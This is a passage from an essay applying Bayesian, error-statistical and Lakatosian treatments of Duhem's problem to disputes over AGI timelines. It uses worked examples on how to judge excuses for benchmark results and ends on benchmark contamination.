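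Ruth and Omar move in opposite directions on *a*. Ruth's probability for it falls to 0.21, while Omar's rises from 0.6 to 0.65. Omar mostly expected AGI soon, so he thought a high score was more likely from a sound test than from a poor one. With these figures, anyone whose prior for *h* was below about 0.44 comes to trust the test more, and anyone above that comes to trust it less. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, call movement in opposite directions "contrary updating" and movement in the same direction "parallel updating". They prove that contrary updating can be rational when a second factor, in this case *h*, also affects the result and people have different priors about that factor. The proof does not show that people in any actual dispute are updating rationally.

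Dorling contrasts Newton's theory with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, when in fact they rose. To save the theory, a Marxist could say that workers had more power within the system than Marx assumed, or that employers were kinder. But Marx had to be almost certain that neither was true, because his prediction of revolution depended on both being false. Most rival theories also led people to expect rising living standards. Marx's theory therefore had an auxiliary that was hard to doubt and rivals that predicted the result, while Newton's had a doubtful auxiliary and rivals that did no better. Raising *a* to 0.95 makes Ruth's auxiliary similarly hard to doubt, and letting the rival view predict the score gives her Marx's other difficulty. The table shows her posterior for *h* under each combination, with 0.01 (1/50 of 0.5) representing Newton's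 position.

| Likelihood of a high score when only *a* is true | Prior of *a* 0.6 | Prior of *a* 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

In the top row, where the rivals did not expect the result either, Ruth's confidence in the test hardly matters, which fits Dorling's lesson. In the lower rows it matters a great deal, more than whether the rivals gave the score a probability of 0.5 or 0.9, because in Dorling's formula the damage to *h* depends on *r* multiplied by the odds on *a*. The top row seldom applies to high scores, because the long-timeline camp's opponents usually expected them. The camp's defence then rests on how much it doubted the test before the result.

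All of these figures assume that *h* without *a* gave the high score a probability of 0.5, which is an average over everything that might replace *a*, weighted by how plausible each replacement was. If the available replacements made a high score only 10% likely, Ruth's *h* would fall to 0.42 instead of 0.78, with *a* at 0.6 and the other likelihoods at 0.5. Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, uses this kind of average to explain the difference between Neptune and Vulcan. He treats a core claim and its auxiliaries as a single model and compares models by the average probability each gave to the observations. Adding an unseen planet made the path of Uranus far more probable on Newton's theory. Adding one inside Mercury's orbit helped very little once Costa took account of what astronomers had already observed. In 2024, Marcus predicted that checkable methods would help mathematics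 most, which supports a fairly high likelihood for later successes in mathematics.

A failed prediction can even make the core claim more probable. Dorling's example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of two, and nobody could explain the discrepancy. But without such currents, even a roughly correct result would have been extremely unlikely, so physicists took the experiment as support for the theory. The AI Futures Project reasoned similarly when it became more confident of early AGI after a speed-up that it had thought very unlikely. That was reasonable if the speed-up would have been even less likely on a long-timeline view.

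### When the score is low

The same calculation applies to the short-timeline camp after a low score. Let *h* be "AGI will arrive within a few years" and *a* be "the testers ran the model at its best", and suppose that together they rule out a low score. With the same priors and likelihoods as in the first example, a forecaster who gave *h* a probability of 0.9 lowers it to 0.78 and gives *a* only 0.13. One who gave *h* 0.3 lowers it to 0.15 and gives *a* 0.51. The short-timeline forecaster now doubts the test, with the same justification as Ruth had.

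The size of the update also depends on how strongly rival views predicted the result. People with long timelines usually expect low scores on tests of general ability. If they gave a low score on this test a probability of 0.9, assuming the set-up was good, the first forecaster has to lower their probability for the core claim to 0.71.

The auxiliary also needs a meaning that doesn't depend on *h*. Dorling gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who could explain parents' denials of a patient's account by saying that they had repressed the memory. Dorling says Freud's followers would have to state, without relying on the theory, the circumstances in which people repress memories. Otherwise no evidence could count against the theory. "At its best" has the same weakness if it means whichever set-up would have produced a high score. To be a usable auxiliary, it has to specify particular tools, a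 budget and a number of attempts.

High and low scores do differ in one important way, which Dorling illustrates with two physics experiments. Both tested whether certain correlations between measurements were as strong as quantum theory predicts. Holt did not find correlations that strong, but Clauser did. Dorling uses illustrative starting probabilities of 45% that quantum theory is true, 80% that Holt's apparatus was sensitive enough, and only 50% that Clauser's was. Holt's result lowers the probability of quantum theory to 14%. Clauser's result then raises it to 89%, even allowing a 1% chance that the correlations were a fluke, and lowers the probability that Holt's apparatus was sensitive enough to about 7%. Clauser's result counts for more, even though his apparatus was less trusted, because a bad apparatus could easily have hidden the correlations but was unlikely to produce them.

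A low AI score resembles Holt's result, since a poor scaffold can hide an ability that a model has. A later high score in a better set-up can therefore outweigh it, if the testers can rule out luck and leaked answers. If the model also scores low in the better set-up, poor testing becomes a much weaker explanation, and more of the blame falls on the short timeline.

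## Whether the Bayesian division of blame is more than opinion

Dorling's method gives a definite answer only after someone supplies the probabilities. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, compares using it to a homework exercise in which the philosopher starts from the scientists' verdict and looks for probabilities that produce it. Other probabilities would produce the opposite verdict, so finding a suitable set doesn't show that the scientists blamed the right assumption. Mayo notes that the philosopher John Worrall made similar criticisms in 1993. John Earman, who is more sympathetic to Bayesian methods, called Dorling's solution a "highly qualified success". He thought it represented Duhem's problem in an illuminating way but, on Mayo's reading, did not solve it.

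Some of the probabilities are also hard to estimate. Dorling needs the probability of the result if Newton's theory is false, which is an average over every alternative, including theories nobody has thought of yet. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Mayo quotes, considered such figures "utterly intractable", because estimating them would mean predicting the future course of science. Likewise, to say how likely a high score was if AGI is less than ten years away, forecasters would have to consider every possible route to AGI. On some of those routes, models might do badly on today's tests until shortly before AGI arrives.

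In *Response to Howson and Laudan* (1997), Mayo goes further and calls the Bayesian's conclusion a tautology, that people who end up with a high degree of belief in a claim find it probable. This is an overstatement, because under Bayes' rule Ruth can't blame the test and leave her core claim untouched. But the rule doesn't determine whether 0.6 was a reasonable initial probability that the test was sound.

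### Testing the auxiliary by itself

Mayo's alternative, error statistics, uses probability to describe how reliable a test procedure is and assigns no probabilities to hypotheses. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits it and the procedure would very probably have produced a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. Investigators can test an auxiliary this way without deciding how likely the core claim is, much as a doctor can test for a throat infection without first listing every other possible cause of the symptoms.

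Suppose a model scores 80% on a 400-question benchmark, and sceptics say that leaked questions account for 20 of those percentage points. The testers write 400 new questions of equal difficulty, and the model scores 78%. If the sceptics were right, it should have scored about 60%, and the chance of a drop of two points or less would be under one in a million. The claim that leakage contributed much less than 20 points has therefore passed a severe test. The claim that it contributed less than three points has not, because a three-point leak would still produce a drop that small more than a third of the time. The test also assumes that the new questions are as hard as the old ones, which the testers can check by giving both sets to the same people.

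Mayo's main historical case is the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how far starlight bends as it passes the Sun. Einstein's theory predicted twice the deflection that Newton's law implied, and the measurements favoured Einstein. Newton's defenders spent about three years proposing other causes. One suggested that air cooled by the Moon's shadow had acted as a lens. Critics replied that this effect would be far too small without a drop in temperature that nobody had observed. The physicist Oliver Lodge had a personal reason to defend Newton, since he believed he could communicate with his dead son through the ether. Given beliefs like his, Dorling's calculation could make it almost certain that something other than gravity had bent the light. Other scientists gave his conviction no weight and examined the causes he proposed.

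The same expeditions provide a case in which blaming an auxiliary was justified. One set of photographs, from Sobral in Brazil, agreed with the Newtonian prediction. Arthur Eddington, who favoured Einstein, argued that the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. The observers' notes recorded a serious change of focus, and the analysis depended on knowing that change to within 0.03 mm. Newton's supporters had a strong motive to resist this explanation, but according to Mayo they could find no grounds for doing so.

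Severity also depends on how many explanations people have tried. Mayo imagines a researcher who expects a treatment to cause lung cancer, finds no extra cases, and then searches the data for something that might have hidden the effect, such as vitamins the patients took. Such a search often finds something by chance. If a critic checks a sound benchmark for 20 unrelated faults, and each check gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

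Laudan objected that Mayo risked solving a different problem from Duhem's, because scientists also judge large theories by their scope and explanatory power. Mayo replied that philosophers had given up on the original problem too early. The eclipse case supports Mayo when the dispute is about a mirror or a lens. Laudan's point has more force for AGI timelines, because nobody can rerun the next ten years. A severe test can show that a benchmark is sound, but people still have to decide what its results imply about 2036.

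Mayo and the Bayesians also disagree about how to read a test result. In an example of Colin Howson's, which Mayo recasts as a college entrance test, students who are ready for college always pass and unready students pass 5% of the time. Mary passes, but she comes from a group in which only one student in a thousand is ready. Bayes' rule gives a 98% probability that she is unready. Mayo objects that no result could have shown Mary to be ready, and that the same pass would have counted as good evidence of readiness if half of her group had been ready. But the pass multiplies the odds that Mary is ready by 20 in either group, so people who disagree about her group can still agree on that factor. The odds rise from 1:999 to about 1:50 in the first group, and from 1:1 to 20:1 in the second.

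### What the refutation does by itself

The philosopher Michael Strevens accepted part of the criticism. In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), he argued that the standard solution begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution. He kept Bayes' rule and looked for a better way to apply it.

He starts from the claim that the posterior mixes two effects. The result refutes the combination "*h* and *a*", and it may also bear on *h* in other ways. The evidence in his invented Newstein example does both. Likewise, a company might announce that its new model achieved a high score and cost ten times as much to train as the last one. The score refutes a sceptic's combination of core claim and auxiliary, while the cost may make long timelines more plausible. The sceptic's posterior after the whole announcement would not show how much the refutation alone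 had changed their confidence in the core claim.

To isolate the refutation, Strevens considers what the probability of *h* would be if a person learned only that *h* and *a* are not both true. Call this Q(h). It is the probability of "*h* without *a*" divided by the probability that the two are not both true:

Q(h) = P(h ∧ ¬a) / P(¬(h ∧ a)).

The probability of "*h* without *a*" is P(h)(1 − P(a | h)), and the probability that both are true is P(a | h)P(h). Therefore

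Q(h) = P(h)(1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h)P(h)).

Here P(a | h) is the probability of the auxiliary if the core claim is true, which equals P(a) when the two are independent. The table shows Q(h) for several starting points.

| Prior of *h* | P(a \| h) = 0.3 | P(a \| h) = 0.6 | P(a \| h) = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

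The refutation always lowers the probability of *h*, unless *h* was already certain or *a* already ruled out, and it lowers it more when *a* was well supported. The formula is simpler in odds:

new odds on h = old odds on h × (1 − P(a | h)).

The multiplier does not depend on P(h), so Ruth and Omar both had to multiply their odds by 0.4. The formula also does not require the probability of the result under every alternative to *h*, which Salmon thought nobody could estimate.

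That probability returns when somebody wants the full posterior, which includes one more factor:

new odds on h = old odds on h × (1 − P(a | h)) × P(e | h ∧ ¬a) / P(e | ¬h).

The last fraction covers everything else that the evidence contributes. It equals 1, making Q(h) the true posterior, when the result was as likely with *h* true and *a* false as with *h* false. For the same method to give the right posterior for *a* too, the result must have been equally likely in all three surviving cases, as it was in the first example of Ruth and Omar. This condition was not met in Dorling's moon example, where the refutation alone would have reduced the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.78. Dorling's answer was 0.897 because the rivals' difficulty with the moon made the last fraction about 2.4, which offset nearly all of that reduction.

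In 2005 Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman argued that treating Q(h) as the posterior requires a much stronger assumption than it seems to and oversimplifies Duhem's problem. Strevens replied that he had offered the formula to measure one part of the evidence's effect, which need not equal the total. This is a fair defence of the formula, but anyone who wants a final probability still has to estimate the other part. Gershman thinks cases in which the other part matters are probably rare, but the moon, the standard example in this literature, is one of them. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* (2024) compares the two methods and prefers Dorling's.

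### Glorious and desperate rescues

Strevens distinguishes glorious rescues of a core claim from desperate ones, and the difference lies in how probable *h* and *a* were beforehand. If the two are independent, his formula implies that

Q(h) / Q(a) = old odds on h / old odds on a,

so whichever was more probable before the refutation is still more probable after it.

Suppose that *h* had a probability of 0.9 and *a* only 0.3. The refutation leaves *h* at 0.86 and *a* at 0.04. Some replacement for *a* is almost certainly true, so it makes sense to look for one, and finding it would be a glorious rescue. If the priors are swapped, *h* falls to 0.04 and *a* only to 0.86. A defender of *h* could propose the same replacement, but that would be a desperate rescue, because it would deny a probable auxiliary to save an improbable claim.

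A glorious rescue, by this standard, can still fail. When astronomers posited Vulcan, Newton's law was still far better supported than the assumption that all the planets were known. Positing Vulcan was therefore a glorious rescue, as positing Neptune had been, even though Vulcan turned out not to exist.

Because of this distinction, the wording of an excuse is also a poor guide to its quality. A long-timeline writer might recommend a benchmark as a test of general ability, then call it narrow once a model has passed. Without new evidence about the benchmark, the writer is attempting a desperate rescue. Another writer who had given good reasons to doubt the benchmark all along can also call it narrow and lose little confidence in long timelines. The same applies to a short-timeline writer who blames a poor set-up for a low score.

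### How a rational person can avoid ever being wrong

Gershman used Strevens's formula to explain why people often keep their beliefs despite contrary evidence. By his account, a perfectly rational person would do the same if they had a strong prior for the core claim, considered only a few replacement auxiliaries plausible, and expected each of those to make the observed result nearly certain. The result is then almost certain if the core claim *h* is true and the auxiliary *a* is false, and *h* loses little probability.

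Some psychological experiments suggest that people think this way. When Perfors and Navarro asked people to invent rules that pick out numbers between 1 and 1,000, 83% of the rules covered at most a fifth of the numbers. Schulz and Sommerville showed four-year-olds a cause that worked only some of the time, and the children inferred that something hidden was blocking it instead of accepting that it worked at random. Gershman acknowledges that motivated reasoning could explain much of the same behaviour, and he does not conclude that people are perfectly rational.

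His mathematics protects a belief less than it appears to. He represents the second condition by a prior on which a few auxiliaries have nearly all the probability, though nobody knows in advance which ones. Because this prior treats all the candidates alike, each of ten candidates has an average probability of one in ten before the result. If only one of them fits a surprising score, that score had a probability of just 0.1 given *h* without *a*. The first surprise can therefore hurt the belief, but it moves the probability to the candidate that fits, so more surprises of the same kind do little harm. A strong prior for *h* also helps less than it seems to, because it does not reduce the share of the odds that a person loses.

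Gershman did not study people who read AI results, but his three conditions can be compared with how the two camps argue. The first, a strong prior, is common among well-known advocates and less common in published forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's. Someone who gives the central hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and the auxiliary 0.6 falls to 0.29 on the central hypothesis under Strevens's formula, so a moderate prior offers little protection. The second condition fits better, because the camps keep returning to the same five auxiliaries, although several of these can be partly true at once. The third usually fails, because a suspicion that a test measures something narrow is compatible with a high score but doesn't make one nearly certain. A reader who relies on such suspicions should lose more confidence than Gershman's model implies.

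A belief may also survive because people treat the evidence against it as exceptions. In research on stereotypes that Gershman reviews, Weber and Crocker found that people revised a stereotype more when the traits that contradicted it were spread across many individuals than when they were concentrated in a few, probably because a few people are easy to treat as exceptions. Long-timeline readers can similarly treat successes in mathematics and coding as exceptions, because a single auxiliary hypothesis about checkable answers covers both. They would find it harder to dismiss the same number of successes across law, management and teaching, where that hypothesis doesn't apply.

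### Evidence that both camps can use

Sometimes a separate check settles a dispute about an auxiliary. In the 1920s Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson ran similar experiments on charged particles, but only Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen. As Gershman recounts, Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick then had Pettersson's assistants watch the screen under conditions in which no particles could have been emitted. They reported flashes at the same rate. This showed that the assistants were unreliable, which people could accept whatever they believed about the particles.

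Such evidence also fits into the Bayesian calculation. Suppose Ruth and Omar, who both gave the test a 0.6 probability of being sound, have it audited before the high score arrives. They agree that a favourable report is five times as likely if the test is sound as if it is unsound, and that the reverse holds for an unfavourable report. The table shows the probability each gives to "current methods will not reach AGI within ten years" after the high score.

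| Audit | Probability that the test is sound, before the score | Ruth after the score | Omar after the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Favourable | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Unfavourable | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The final figures would be the same if the audit came after the score. In either case, Ruth and Omar still disagree about AGI, because their priors did not come from Bayes' rule and the audit has no direct bearing on those priors. But both give the high score more weight if the audit report is favourable and less if it is unfavourable.

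This works only if both of them trust the auditor. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it does not, and each group became more confident of its original view. Jern and colleagues showed that this can be rational if readers suspect researchers of bias. Ruth might similarly suspect an auditor paid by an AI company. A check like Chadwick's is less open to that suspicion because anyone can repeat it. For a multiple-choice test, testers could give the model the answer options without the questions. If it still scored far above chance, both camps would have reason to doubt that a high score on that test requires general ability.

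## Lakatos's test for repairs that are progressive or degenerating

A separate check can show whether one auxiliary hypothesis was at fault after one result. But over several years, a forecaster may replace a dozen auxiliaries, each time for a plausible reason. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging the whole series of replacements in "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), which he edited with Alan Musgrave.

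### The hard core and the protective belt

Lakatos thought scientists work within research programmes, which last much longer than any single theory. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its members have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, such as the list of known planets, surrounds the core. When a prediction fails, members criticize the belt and leave the core alone. Lakatos called this rule the negative heuristic.

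A programme also has a positive heuristic, which is a rough plan for improving the belt. Newton started with a single point-like planet moving round a fixed, point-like sun. His third law ruled that model out, so he let both bodies move round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave the bodies a size, made them spin and let the planets pull on one another. Lakatos thinks Newton must have known that the early models were false. Most of these changes came from the theory itself, before Newton looked closely at the data.

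To show how long members can protect a core, Lakatos invented a physicist who lives before Einstein and uses Newton's theory to calculate the path of a small, newly discovered planet. The planet strays from that path. The physicist proposes that an unknown planet, too small for existing telescopes to detect, is pulling on it. Three years later astronomers have a bigger telescope, but they don't find the unknown planet. He suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it and calculates where the cloud must be. A satellite finds no cloud. He suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, and a second satellite finds no field. He never counts these results against Newton, and either he thinks of another auxiliary or everyone forgets the matter.

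The physicist is stubborn but not evasive, because each time he told astronomers what to look for. Finding any of the three would have been a triumph for Newton's theory. If he had said only that some unknown influence was at work, he would have protected the core equally well but given astronomers nothing to look for.

### Progressive and degenerating series

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be successive versions of a theory with the same hard core. Each version changes the belt to deal with a result that did not fit, and must also keep whatever remains unrefuted in the version before it. Lakatos defines "progressive" and "degenerating" as follows.

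- The series is **theoretically progressive** if each new version predicts some new fact that people did not previously expect.
- It is also **empirically progressive** if some of those new predictions turn out to be true.
- It is **progressive** if it meets both conditions, and **degenerating** if it does not.

Anyone can check the theoretical condition immediately by working out what the new version implies, but the empirical condition may take indefinitely long to check. Lakatos required every repair to predict something new, but he only required one of these predictions to come true every now and then.

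By these definitions, the invented physicist's series is theoretically progressive but still degenerating, because nobody found the planet, the cloud or the field. (Later in the essay, Lakatos describes the story as one in which the predictions were finally verified, which is not how he first told it.)

The same definitions apply to AI forecasts. Suppose a model outscores people on a test of judgment, and someone with long timelines replies that the test is too narrow. By itself, that reply predicts nothing new. It becomes theoretically progressive if the person adds that the same model will do worse than people on week-long projects with no stated goal. Suppose models then succeed at those projects, and the person makes the same prediction about month-long projects and later about year-long ones. If each new prediction fails, the series is degenerating, like the physicist's. Someone with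 short timelines can produce a similar series by blaming low scores on one missing tool after another, if the scores stay low each time testers supply the tool.

Some repairs reduce what a theory predicts. If a forecaster redefines "general ability" to exclude whatever models have just learned to do, the contradiction disappears only because the definition has changed. Lakatos regarded such reinterpretations as unscientific.

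Lakatos also held that scientists reject a core only when a better rival is available, one that explains the old programme's successes and correctly predicts further facts. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades as one unsolved difficulty among many, and it became a refutation of Newton only when Einstein's theory explained it. This requirement fits AGI timelines poorly, because the obvious rival to "AGI by 2030" is "no AGI by 2030", which predicts very little about anything else. Musgrave and Charles Pigden, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), doubt that Lakatos always insisted on a rival, because he seemed willing to let people give up Marxism without one. On that reading, someone can lose confidence in an early date without a theory of why AGI will take longer.

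### Three senses of "ad hoc"

People usually call an assumption ad hoc when someone adopts it only to save a claim and nothing else supports it. Lakatos distinguished three faults the term can refer to.

| Label | Fault | Lakatos's example |
|---|---|---|
| ad hoc₁ | The new version predicts no new facts | Galileo's theory that objects on Earth naturally move in circles |
| ad hoc₂ | It predicts new facts, but none of them turns out to be true | The Bohr–Kramers–Slater theory of 1924, in atomic physics |
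| ad hoc₃ | It may predict new facts correctly, but it is a patch that does not come from the programme's own plan | Max Planck's radiation formula as he first gave it in 1900 |

Two versions of the same repair can have different faults. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz saved the ether by proposing that bodies change their dimensions as they move through it. He admitted that he could not test this, because nobody understood the forces between molecules, so his version predicted nothing new at the time. George Fitzgerald independently proposed a version that made new predictions, but experiments soon showed they were false.

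Lakatos needed the ad hoc₃ category partly because of a loophole in his definitions. A forecaster could explain away a surprising score, add an unrelated prediction that memory chips will become more expensive, and claim progress when they do. To rule this out, Lakatos required the addition to be more closely connected to the rest of the theory. He conceded that this brought back some of the reliance on simplicity that he had criticised in Duhem. People can still disagree about whether a particular repair belongs to a programme's plan, so the ad hoc₃ label is the hardest of the three to apply fairly.

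### Popper's condition

Lakatos built on the work of Karl Popper, who allowed scientists to save a theory with an auxiliary only if they could test the auxiliary independently of the result that had prompted it. The proposal of a planet beyond Uranus met this condition because astronomers could look for the planet, but the claim that Newton's law applies to every planet except Mercury does not. Popper later added that some of the independent tests must succeed.

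Lakatos considered this rule too strict because every theory has unexplained exceptions, and he saw no harm in listing them as exceptions for a while, provided that scientists still regard them as problems to solve. He also considered it too lax because it allows the unrelated prediction about memory chips, which anyone can test independently.

Popper also wanted scientists to agree beforehand which observations would refute their theory. In a 1973 lecture printed in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), Lakatos replied that some Newtonians would have been as baffled by this request as some Marxists. Forecasters have less excuse for being baffled, because anyone who expects AGI by the end of 2028 and has said what they would count as AGI has already named an observation that would refute the forecast.

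### What counts as a new fact

Lakatos at first required a new fact to be improbable, or even impossible, in the light of earlier knowledge, so finding another white swan would not count. But astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, so by this standard the explanation earned his theory no credit. According to Musgrave and Pigden, Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's proposal that a known fact also counts as new if scientists did not devise the programme's core to explain it. Einstein had designed general relativity to solve other problems, and the correct figure for Mercury was a by-product. Musgrave and Pigden consider Zahar's change an improvement, though they note that some people might call it ad hoc.

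John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes rejected the idea that timing matters. Lakatos reports Keynes's argument that the probability of a theory depends on the theory and the evidence, not on which came first. Bayes' rule supports him, since it has no term for when the evidence was found. Timing still matters indirectly. If someone picks an auxiliary because it fits a score they have already seen, it will fit that score whether or not it is true, so the fit is not a test. A score that doesn't exist yet can test the auxiliary, because nobody could have picked the auxiliary to fit it.

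Zahar's version is therefore the better principle, but it is hard to apply to AI. Anyone who built a forecasting model in 2026 had seen years of benchmark scores, and outsiders can't tell which scores influenced the model. A curve fitted to METR's published time horizons deserves no credit for matching them, but it deserves some if the next published horizon falls on the curve. Even then, the prediction counts only if the other side did not share it. If both camps expect high scores in mathematics, another high score there supports neither.

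### Meehl's condition for defending a theory

Lakatos's test judges a repair by what happens afterwards. The American psychologist Paul Meehl wanted to know whether a theory was worth repairing in the first place. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, complained that theories in the "soft" areas of psychology are usually neither refuted nor corroborated, but fade away as people lose interest. Meehl (1990) asked when such a theory is close enough to the truth to be worth amending, and when psychologists should "give it up as a bad job".

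*Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) argues that a Lakatosian defence is worth making if the theory has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. The repair should also leave the theory's core unchanged, follow from that core and lead to something new. Popper had earlier stressed the same need for risky predictions. In a passage quoted in *Heads I win, tails you lose*, he says the 1919 eclipse test was impressive because observers could have found no effect, which everybody before Einstein would have expected.

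Many predictions carry little risk. Lakatos quotes Meehl's observation that better instruments and more data usually make a test harder for a theory in physics to pass, but easier for one in psychology. Physicists often predict a particular number, so more precise measurements leave less room for error, whereas psychologists often predict only that two groups will differ, and a large enough sample will reveal some difference between almost any two groups. "Models will score higher next year" is like the psychologists' predictions.

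An invented example shows how much this matters. Lena and Tom each have a theory about AI progress, and readers initially give each theory a probability of 10%. Before each of three tests, Lena predicts which of ten equally likely ranges the best score will fall into, and she is right every time. Tom predicts only that the score will rise, which everyone already considers 95% likely, and he is also right every time. The three results are independent, and each theory, if true, guaranteed its predictions.

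| | Chance of three successes if the theory is false | Probability after three successes | Probability after a later failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 98% |
| Tom | 86% | 11% | 5% |

The last column applies Strevens's formula for the effect of a refutation, with a probability of 0.6 for the auxiliary. Lena's theory is still almost certainly true after the failure, so it makes sense for her to look for a faulty auxiliary (a glorious rescue, in Strevens's terms). Tom has had just as many successes, but his theory isn't worth that effort.

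Real forecasters rarely earn as much credit as Lena. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so three correct forecasts may amount to little more than one correct guess about the general trend. The forecasts must also support the claim that now needs defending. Correctly predicting time horizons shows that a person understands how quickly horizons grow, but not that any particular horizon amounts to AGI.

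### Objections about time and hindsight

Paul Feyerabend argued in the same 1970 volume that the test has no practical force without a time limit. A series that looks degenerating may be the start of a long advance, so without a limit no one ever has to give it up. But if Lakatos sets a limit, Feyerabend's question is "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos had made the same objection to rejecting theories at the first failure.

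According to Musgrave and Pigden, Lakatos replied that he was offering a way to appraise programmes, not advice about which ones to work on. He allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme if they openly admitted its failures, including any lack of new predictions. Feyerabend thought this was hardly different from allowing everything. Musgrave and Pigden compare Lakatos's position to a state whose police can call people criminals but never arrest them. They found no developed answer in his surviving letters and consider the problem open.

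Lakatos's reply is more useful to people who read forecasts than to scientists choosing what to work on. Readers need to know how far to trust a forecast now, and a public list of failed predictions helps them judge that whether or not the forecaster carries on. A government that has to decide something this year also needs an estimate of how likely early AGI is, which the label "degenerating" doesn't provide.

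Another objection is that the test's verdict may come too late or be wrong. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves round the Sun. Astronomers first detected the shift in 1838, nearly three centuries after he published the theory and long after they had accepted it. In a 1974 study of IQ research, done with Lakatos's help, Peter Urbach judged that the programme explaining group differences by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported very large differences in IQ scores between generations. Heredity could not explain them, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers. Musgrave and Pigden call this at least a bit embarrassing for Lakatos's method, though Lakatos had accepted that such judgments are slow and fallible.

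Delay is less of a problem for dated forecasts, because someone who predicts AGI by 2028 can't wait until 2035 without changing the prediction. "AGI is decades away" could survive for decades, although the arrival of AGI would refute it at once. In either case, testers can write fresh questions or improve a set-up within weeks or months, so people can judge many repairs long before they can judge the core claim.

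### Whether a forecasting camp is a research programme

The two camps are not research programmes in Lakatos's full sense. A person can belong to either one without building a theory or running an experiment, just by responding to each new result. The members don't all share one core claim, and they have no common plan for improving their auxiliaries. Lakatos had a low opinion of this way of working even within science, where he called a patched-up series of trial and error "immature science" and said it could make some correct predictions and still be worthless on the whole.

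Lakatos wrote in a footnote that the ideas of progressive and degenerating shifts could be extended beyond science to any rational discussion. He had already applied them to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose work on induction made no empirical predictions. Musgrave and Pigden explain that Carnap set out to show how facts partly confirm scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos complained that Carnap had drifted into less interesting problems, some of which Carnap's own project had created. Debates about AGI can drift in the same way if people argue for months about the scoring rules of one benchmark and forget what the score would show about AGI.

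The test therefore works best on a named person or group that has published a dated series of claims, such as the AI Futures Project with its regular updates. It is too easy to pass when applied to a whole camp. A large, loose group will nearly always include somebody who predicted the latest result, and the other members can claim that success without having shared the prediction. Researchers who build larger models and measure the results do have a research programme, but a better model supports a forecast only if that forecast gave the improvement a higher probability than rival forecasts did.

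### A checklist for auxiliaries

Five questions cover most of what these philosophers recommend. The last comes from Duhem's advice to judge one's own system as severely as other people's. An auxiliary can fail the first question and still be true. Le Verrier, for example, proposed Neptune only after astronomers had noticed the discrepancy in Uranus's orbit. In such cases, the answers to the next three questions matter more.

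1. **Did anyone state it before the result?** A dated statement shows that the person did not choose the auxiliary to fit the score.
2. **Can people test it separately?** The test must not rely on the result that prompted the auxiliary, or on the core claim it protects.
3. **Does it predict something new?** The prediction should be specific, connected to the rest of the view, and different from what the other camp expects.
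4. **Did that prediction come true?** If nobody has checked, the auxiliary is still only a suggestion.
5. **Does the person apply it equally to welcome results?** Someone who blames a poor set-up for a low score should also ask whether an unusually elaborate one produced a high score.

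## Benchmark contamination as an explanation of high scores

People with long timelines often explain a high score by contamination, meaning that the model's training data contained test items or close copies of them. This explanation does well on the checklist's second question because researchers can look for leaked items without assuming anything about when AGI will arrive. They also have to estimate how much the leak raised the score, which is harder than finding it.

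### Four forms with different consequences

People use the word "contamination" for several practices, some of which do much less damage than others.

| Form | What the developer trained on | What a high score still shows |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leak | The test questions and their answers | Almost nothing about new questions, if most of the test leaked |
| Paraphrase | The same problems in other words, or problems with the same solution | Ability on this type of problem, but perhaps not on related tests |
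| Practice items | Public examples in the test's format, as OpenAI did with its model o3 and ARC-AGI | Ability in that format after practice |
| Tuning | Whatever raised the score on a known test | Ability on similar tasks, which may not extend to other work |

Only a large exact leak makes a score uninformative. Paraphrases, practice and tuning narrow what it shows.

Simple arithmetic limits what an exact leak can do. Suppose that a share *c* of the questions leaked, and that the model answers all of those correctly and a share *p* of the others. Its score is

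p + c(1 − p),

so the leak adds c(1 − p). For a leak to lift a model from a true 30% to 90%, about 86% of the questions must have leaked. A model with a true 90% can gain at most ten points, however many leaked.

This arithmetic fails for paraphrases because they can also help a model answer questions that did not leak. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found equivalents of every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a CodeForces programming test. None of the published filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

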